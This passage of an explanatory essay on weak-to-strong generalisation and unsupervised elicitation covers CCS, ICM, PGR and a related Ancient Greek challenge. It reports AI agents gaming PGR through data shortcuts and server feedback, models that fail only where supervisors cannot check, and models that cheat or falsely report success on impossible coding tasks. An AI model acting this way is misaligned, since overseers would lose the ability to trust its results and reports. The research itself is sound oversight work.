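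Mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial, and it makes the subject of each claim stand out more than usual. The result for bootstrapping is more worrying, because the method was good at the maths. A supervisor who checked only the maths would have seen nothing wrong, even though the method had labelled the other half of the data as if a political opinion were fact.

### Ensembles and easy labels as remedies

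A less salient concept may be the one wanted, so Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA components. In one version, each probe voted with a weight of +1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. Combining probes can average out unrelated errors, but if most of them partly follow political stance, the combined prediction will too.

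In another version, each probe's weight was proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1), with the AUROC measured on easy labelled examples, the number comparisons. A probe that scored 0.9 would count about 20 times as much as one that scored 0.6. The hope is that unsupervised methods find the candidate concepts in the hard data and the easy labels eliminate the wrong ones. A simpler mixture trained one probe on both the CCS loss for the hard data and the usual supervised loss for the easy data.

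No remedy worked across all three challenges. PCA ensembles were the only methods that put facts ahead of political stance, but they didn't put explicitness ahead of toxicity. On the mix of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the maths solutions less well than other methods did.

This was a severe test of easy labels, because comparing two numbers has little in common with judging a politician's claim. Adding more of Marks and Tegmark's simple data sets made little difference in early trials on GSM8K, but those data sets also consist of simple statements. Easy political claims, labelled by people of different political views, would be a fairer guide to hard ones.

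### The Ancient Greek challenge

The experiments above have answer keys, so the researchers could see when a method failed. In April 2026, a learner of Ancient Greek posted *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, in which other people had to supervise a model without an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 had made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from the third chapter of a textbook. Entrants had to get a perfect answer from that model without knowing any Greek. They could give it every Greek textbook, but not the answer.

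The mistakes were in the accents. An acute accent on a word's last vowel normally becomes grave when another word follows, so Ἑλληνικός ("Greek") becomes Ἑλληνικὸς in Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος ("Greek word"). Other rules apply before the words for "is" and "are". Opus 4.6 changed some of the accents and missed others.

The author's follow-up, *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, reports that the model did know these rules. When asked to translate the passage into English and back into Greek, it got every accent right, although it missed one other spelling change. It could also correct the exercise after several hints, but only someone who knew the answer could give the right hints and tell when to stop.

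None of the 20 or so entries the author received succeeded with Opus 4.6. Most entrants asked the model to check its work or to choose the best of many attempts, and on average this worked worse than just giving it the exercise. The model hardly ever identified accents as something to check, and it never produced the right form of some words, so there was no correct answer to select. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent about $100 on an automated attempt, which also failed. One entry got a correct answer with general instructions about effort and strictness, but only after the author had revealed the solution.

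Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after the challenge began, and the model solved the exercise on its first attempt when allowed to reason before answering. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a slightly reformatted version. The author suspected that Opus 4.7 might split accented Greek text into tokens more cleanly, but a commenter compared the two Claude models and found almost no difference in how they split the text.

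This is one exercise with one model, and no entrant is known to have used CCS or ICM, but it still illustrates knowledge that people couldn't draw out because they didn't know what to ask for. The author guesses that Opus 4.6 was answering as an English speaker learning Greek would. If so, the prominent concept was a learner's answer, when the author wanted a native speaker's. The later models' success suggests that general progress can remove such failures, but someone who knew the accents had to confirm that the new answers were right.

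### Whether truth becomes more prominent in larger models

A more general reply to the objection is that truth becomes more salient as models grow, and there is good evidence that larger models represent it more consistently. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 7B, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both.

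Bao and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The test for transfer was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. The models also differ in more than size, and Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger Llama 2 13B.

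*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why this structure develops. True statements tend to appear together, so a model that represents whether the text so far is true can better predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones. But the same reasoning applies to other concepts. Left-wing statements also tend to appear together, so training should make political stance easier to read from the model as well.

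Truth may also be least distinct on the questions where people most need help. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, compared a single truth direction with a probe that could use all of the model's activations. The single direction fell further behind as the share of facts the model couldn't produce increased. Poulis and colleagues found that when judging a statement required arithmetic or real counting, truth became readable only in later layers.

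A clearer representation of truth doesn't answer the objection unless truth also becomes the most salient concept. A larger model should represent truth more clearly, but also what experts believe and what a user wants to hear. In the Alice experiments, one mention of her opinion was enough to make the probes detect that opinion in both an 11-billion-parameter model and Chinchilla, although these models differ in design as well as size. A better test would repeat the political-statement task on models of several sizes from one family and see whether the unsupervised methods switch from detecting stance to detecting facts.

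### When experts and truth differ on 2% of questions

Some competing concepts are so close to truth that even a clear representation of truth may not help. Suppose an expert would mislabel 20 of the 1,000 claims in a data set. A student that learned to give the expert's answers perfectly would be 98% accurate. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 100%, the student's PGR would be (98 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.95.

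Both ways of labelling the claims can be perfectly consistent, so CCS has no reason to prefer the true one. ICM would compare how well the labels predict one another. Suppose the two labellings do equally well on the 980 shared answers. On the other 20, the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 under the expert's labelling and 0.90 under the true one. The expert's labelling then leads by

20 × (log 0.95 − log 0.90) = 1.08

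before ICM multiplies this by its weight α. With the two probabilities reversed, truth would win by the same margin. So everything depends on 20 claims that the supervisor would get wrong. The expert has an advantage there, because the model has read many expert answers and may have read few texts that contradict them.

Labels on easy questions can rule out concepts such as political stance or length, but they can't separate the truth from what an expert would say. Experts are right about easy questions, so both concepts fit the labels perfectly and a weighted ensemble would give them equal weight.

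Checking a random sample isn't much better. A sample of 50 claims has about a 36% chance of including none of the 20, and it takes roughly 150 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the check fails if the answers used to score it come from the same experts. The experts' labelling would score 100% and the true labelling 98%, so the supervisor would confidently choose the wrong concept.

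A few labels from questions on which experiments had proved experts wrong could separate the true answer from what an expert would say. The results must not appear in the model's training data, because once experts accept a correction, an expert would give the true answer too.

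## What a high score says about supervising superhuman models

A student that learns to give an expert's answers instead of the true ones can still have a PGR of 0.95, and real experiments now produce scores that high. On preference data, students recovered about a tenth of the gap in 2023, but AI agents have since found methods that recover nearly all of it.

### An automated search for methods

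In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic released in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents research weak-to-strong generalisation. (Jiaxin Wen is also the first author of the ICM paper.) The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better, or whether a maths solution or a program was correct.

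Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat data. These were training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting the student's own judgements without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the weak model. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

The agents then worked for five days. The researchers had removed the true labels from each agent's workspace, but the agents could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They also shared findings and code with each other. After 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The test data included chat benchmarks that differed from the training data.

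The comparison favoured the agents, who could invent new methods and worked for many more hours, while the researchers tuned existing methods. The agents also benefited from being given different starting directions, such as interpretability or reweighting the data. Without that guidance, they soon settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

### A probe and a model of the supervisor's errors

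One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), the probe that needs no labels:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss. Choose the reading of "true" that agrees with most of the weak labels.
2. Weight each training example. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
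3. Fine-tune the strong model for one pass on examples drawn according to these weights.
4. Make small random changes to the model's adapter weights and move in the directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places.
5. Repeat with 16 random seeds and combine the predictions.

In the fourth step, the score for one pair of replies is

(1 − |p − (1 − p_swapped)|) × |2p − 1|

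where p is the probability that the model gives to the first reply being better, and p_swapped is the same probability after the swap. If p is 0.9 and p_swapped is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that always favours the first reply, with 0.9 both times, gets only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But a model with exactly the opposite opinion, 0.1 and 0.8, also gets 0.72. This step therefore sharpens whatever the student already prefers, and the weak labels have to point it the right way beforehand.

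Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how much to trust each weak label. It starts from the strong model's prediction, averaged over several prompts and both orders of the replies. It then fits a model of the supervisor's error rates, which can vary with features such as the supervisor's confidence and the stability of the strong model's prediction. It doesn't need true labels because it chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

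Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak label says B. If weak labels on such examples are right 60% of the time, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The corrected label still favours A. If the weak labels were right 90% of the time, the result would be 0.21, which favours B. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, its new predictions help re-estimate the error rates, and the process repeats once.

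Both methods take much of their information from the strong model, so they should work only where it can already make useful predictions. The transfer tests support this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. A second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

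Wen and colleagues also tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on the helpfulness of chat replies. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the base model's opinion, since they only asked it to pick A or B in a single token and didn't let it reason first. (The summary describes this as a test of the most effective method, but the full account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The best method remains untested at that scale.)

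### What happens when PGR becomes the target

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the maths and coding data that happened to correlate with the right answers, and some used the server's feedback to learn about the test labels or to pick lucky runs. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns and hadn't predicted any of these shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

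Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but selection can inflate a score even when nobody cheats. If identical runs of a method vary in PGR with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.125 above the average run. The methods themselves use no true labels, but the agents found them using scores from the server, and each score carries some information about the true labels. The weak model could not have given the agents this kind of supervision.

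Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the headline score. A harder test set from the same source isn't enough, because the shortcuts also worked on the harder maths and code test sets. Wen and colleagues recommend searching over several data sets and then testing on entirely new ones.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to develop methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So automated research can produce results that transfer, but Chen and colleagues chose failures that public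 benchmarks can measure, which they contrast with harder problems such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge.

Someone still has to decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgement is systematically unreliable on this task. They expect that agents will eventually propose their own metrics, as researchers proposed PGR, and people would then have to judge those metrics too.

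### What the strong model has already read

Even a legitimate PGR of 0.97 comes from an experiment in which a small model stands in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this analogy could make the problem look too easy. One reason is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly included human-written answers to simple science questions much like those in the test data. The strong models in these experiments have therefore already been trained on examples of the performance that researchers want from them. A superhuman model may have acquired its best abilities through reinforcement learning, with no examples of them in its pretraining data, and these abilities could be harder to elicit.

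Many of the 2023 tasks were easy to elicit. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. On many of these tasks, this worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. They suspect leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the task resembles text the model has read.

Two results suggest that leakage isn't the whole explanation. In the vision experiment, students recovered about half of the gap without having seen any classification labels. With ICM's labels, a model was much better than people at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, so it can't have learned this from human guesses. But many bloggers mention their sex, so the model may have read many posts along with the author's sex.

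The results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating based on how often people solve it, so Burns and colleagues could train models on easy puzzles with correct answers and test them on hard ones. The models improved on average, often on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. If people can label only the easy examples of a task, even perfect labels may not improve a model's performance on the hardest ones.

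### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

The other concern is that a strong model may copy a person's mistakes more readily than a small model's. In Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit them. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. This raises PGR, but it may not apply to human supervisors. To predict text, a language model has to learn how people make mistakes, but it has little need to learn how a half-billion-parameter model does.

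In the 2023 experiments, students gained much less when they could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors than when the errors were random. Students learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions than when the errors came from a small model. When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, even the confidence loss recovered only about 5% of the gap, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

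Human errors are probably more like the reproducible errors than the random ones. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) covers supervision from small models and from people working under time pressure. It describes their errors as systematic because the errors come from failures of reasoning or from social biases.

A direct comparison would train the same student on two equally accurate sets of labels, one from people and one from a small model. Burns and colleagues propose something similar, with third-grade pupils supervising the strongest models. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of a PGR of 0.97 would remain with a human supervisor.

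### Disagreement with the supervisor

Theory can help to identify what the result depends on. Since a student that copies its supervisor perfectly gains nothing, several proofs relate its gain to how much it disagrees. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, start from an identity for squared errors, averaged over the questions:

supervisor's error = student's error + disagreement + 2c

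Here the disagreement is the average of (student − supervisor)², and c is the average of (truth − student) × (student − supervisor). The sign of c depends on whether the student moved towards the truth or away from it.

If the supervisor gives 0.4 to a true statement, whose correct value is 1, the supervisor's squared error is 0.36. The table compares two students that both differ from the supervisor by 0.3.

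| Student's answer | Student's error | Disagreement | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | −0.27 |

The disagreement is the same, but one student has removed three quarters of the error and the other has more than doubled it. Without further assumptions, the most one can guarantee is

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √disagreement)²

which gives (0.6 + 0.3)² = 0.81 here, exactly the error of the worse student.

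Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a much stronger result in 2024, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended it to other measures of error in 2025. If c can't be negative, the student's error falls by at least as much as the disagreement. A supervisor could then measure a guaranteed gain without knowing any true answers.

To ensure this, the proof needs the set of possible students to contain the truth and to be convex (the average of any two students is also a possible student). Training also has to find the student closest to the supervisor's labels. A linear probe on fixed features can satisfy the convexity condition, but fine-tuning a whole language model generally doesn't.

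The theorem also makes the concern about imitation more precise. If the student can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, it fits the labels best by doing so. Its disagreement with the supervisor is then zero, and so is the guaranteed gain. A model that can predict what a person would say may well be able to reproduce that person's mistakes.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, under different, probabilistic assumptions, that training on weak labels leaves an error that can't be removed, even if the strong model refines the labels first. An ideal procedure would do better, but it would require too much computation.

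### When pretraining is a precondition

A student can use weak labels to find a concept only if it can represent that concept. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the inputs vary more along one direction than any other. The right answer depends on the input's position along a second direction, and the weak supervisor uses a direction that is only partly right.

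Principal component analysis (PCA) of unlabelled inputs stands in for pretraining. It helps if the direction of greatest variance is close to the one that determines the right answer.

Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true one. As d grows, with the number of examples growing in proportion, the student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. If pretraining has placed it close enough to the truth, it stays close during training, and the bound on its expected squared distance from the truth moves towards

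7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The first term comes from random noise in training, where δ sets the step size and G the amount of noise. The second comes from the supervisor's errors, and φ limits how far they distort each update. μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. Halving φ would cut the second term to a quarter, but more training on the same labels would not reduce it.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Yao and colleagues consider only tasks without any simple linear or quadratic trend, which is why a student can't learn them from a random start. The student must also start very close to the true direction for the proof to apply, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for the three functions they checked, although in simulations the region that worked extended to about 50 degrees. A student within six degrees has nearly the right answer before it sees a weak label. It still needs the labels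 to distinguish the direction from its opposite, much as labels determine the reading of "true" for the agents' CCS probe.

The bound also limits only the student's distance from the truth. The student outperforms its supervisor only if the supervisor is further away.

Other models produce gains without pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained by linear regression to convergence. With limited examples, this student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that a small nonlinear image network can correct the labels of a linear one early in training and then get worse if training continues. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that pretraining is central for language models.

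A test of this claim used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family compared replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, and each saved version learned from the resulting labels. Roughly the first 15 Pythia versions did not outperform the supervisor. Later ones improved steadily and then levelled off.

This fits the theory, but a model saved early in pretraining is strong only in its number of parameters. It would probably also have done badly with correct labels, so the experiment can't show whether its difficulty was with weak labels or with the task itself. Yao and colleagues also found that a linear probe's accuracy on each version closely predicted the student's performance (R² was about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness). We would expect a strong correlation, because the student was itself a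 linear layer on top of the frozen model.

None of this settles the problem of pretraining leakage. The theory requires the right concept to be prominent after pretraining, whether the model learned it from human answers or in some other way. But the theory does imply that weak labels could fail to elicit a superhuman skill that the model has but that is not prominent.

### Students that fail where the supervisor can't see

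Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors are. A student might behave well on cases the supervisor understands and badly on the rest, which Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They tested for it by giving students a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's.

The weak supervisors were GPT-2 models, and the students were larger GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The supervisor learned from 4,000 correct comparisons and then labelled another 4,000, which were used to train the student to prefer harmless replies. In one version, the student was also rewarded for strengthening its preference for harmful replies whenever it already preferred them. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 comparisons that favoured helpful replies.

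Yang and colleagues counted a case as known to a model if the model, when trained on correct labels, gave the right answer a confidence of at least 0.75. They then looked at the cases that a student got right without the second goal and wrong with it:

deception score = share of these cases that are known to the strong model but not to the weak one

If the second goal spoils 200 answers and 80 of them are in this group, the score is 0.4. The measured scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores were higher with stronger students and weaker supervisors. Preference training gave similar results, including with Mistral-7B and, in further tests, with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

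A stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so the score would rise somewhat even if the spoiled answers were spread at random. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the set of cases that only the student knew, and concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation is that a competing goal can change the student's answer much more easily when the label is 0.55 than when it is 0.95. The student would then follow the competing goal mostly where the supervisor's confidence is low, without representing the supervisor's knowledge. Comparing the score with the size of the group doesn't rule this out.

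The same explanation fits the failure of one remedy. Yang and colleagues trained students only on labels that were correct and confident, and the scores didn't improve. This leaves the student with no supervision on the cases that the weak model doesn't know, so nothing there competes with the second goal. Adding a model of intermediate size between supervisor and student lowered the scores somewhat.

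Even if "deception" is the wrong word, the pattern matters because a supervisor would see good behaviour wherever they could check it. Yang and colleagues found similar scores without a conflicting goal, but they acknowledge that wrong labels from the supervisor could explain these scores.

Osooli and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with Llama models. They measured the share of a student's errors in which the student's confidence in the right answer was below 0.25 while the supervisor's was between 0.25 and 0.75. They trained supervisors by SFT or RLHF, and students by SFT or by reinforcement learning from the supervisor's labels.

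| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF data | HH-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SFT | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher share in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The best predictor of the share was how widely the student's confidence varied (a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings). This follows almost directly from the definition, because a student whose confidence stays near 0.5 can't make confident errors. The standard deviation of the confidence was about 0.12 in the setting with a share of 0.002, compared with 0.30 in the setting with a share of 0.457.

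Osooli and colleagues show that confident errors can cluster where the supervisor is undecided, and that how often they do depends heavily on the training method and the data. Their work doesn't replicate the 2024 experiment, because they didn't add a conflicting goal or compare students with and without one.

### Why PGR leaves this case open

Suppose a supervisor scores 60% on 1,000 questions and the ceiling is 90%. Two students each score 84%, which gives them a PGR of 0.8 and leaves them 60 correct answers short of the ceiling. One student's shortfall is spread evenly across all the questions. The other's is entirely among the 300 questions that the supervisor can't judge, so it scores 20 percentage points below the ceiling on those and matches it on the rest. The second student is much more dangerous to rely on, but PGR can't distinguish the two.

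Researchers could identify the second student by reporting results separately for the questions on which the supervisor is unsure. That works in an experiment because they have the true answers to those questions. With a superhuman model, they could compute a PGR only on questions that people can answer, and such a student behaves well on those.

Burns and colleagues set this problem aside. Their plan assumes that a base model, however capable, has no long-term goals and isn't deceptive before further training, and that the concepts elicited from it are either robust enough for the optimisation that follows or don't need to be. A high PGR doesn't test either assumption. Wen and colleagues measured how accurately the student judged replies, but they report no experiment that trained another model against those judgements. It is therefore unknown whether such a judge would remain reliable as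 a reward model, even with a score of 0.97.

Models that have had further training are not reliably cooperative. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They also argue that errors can end up where nobody looks even without bad intentions. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the work that looks best to a weak supervisor may still be wrong where the supervisor can't check.
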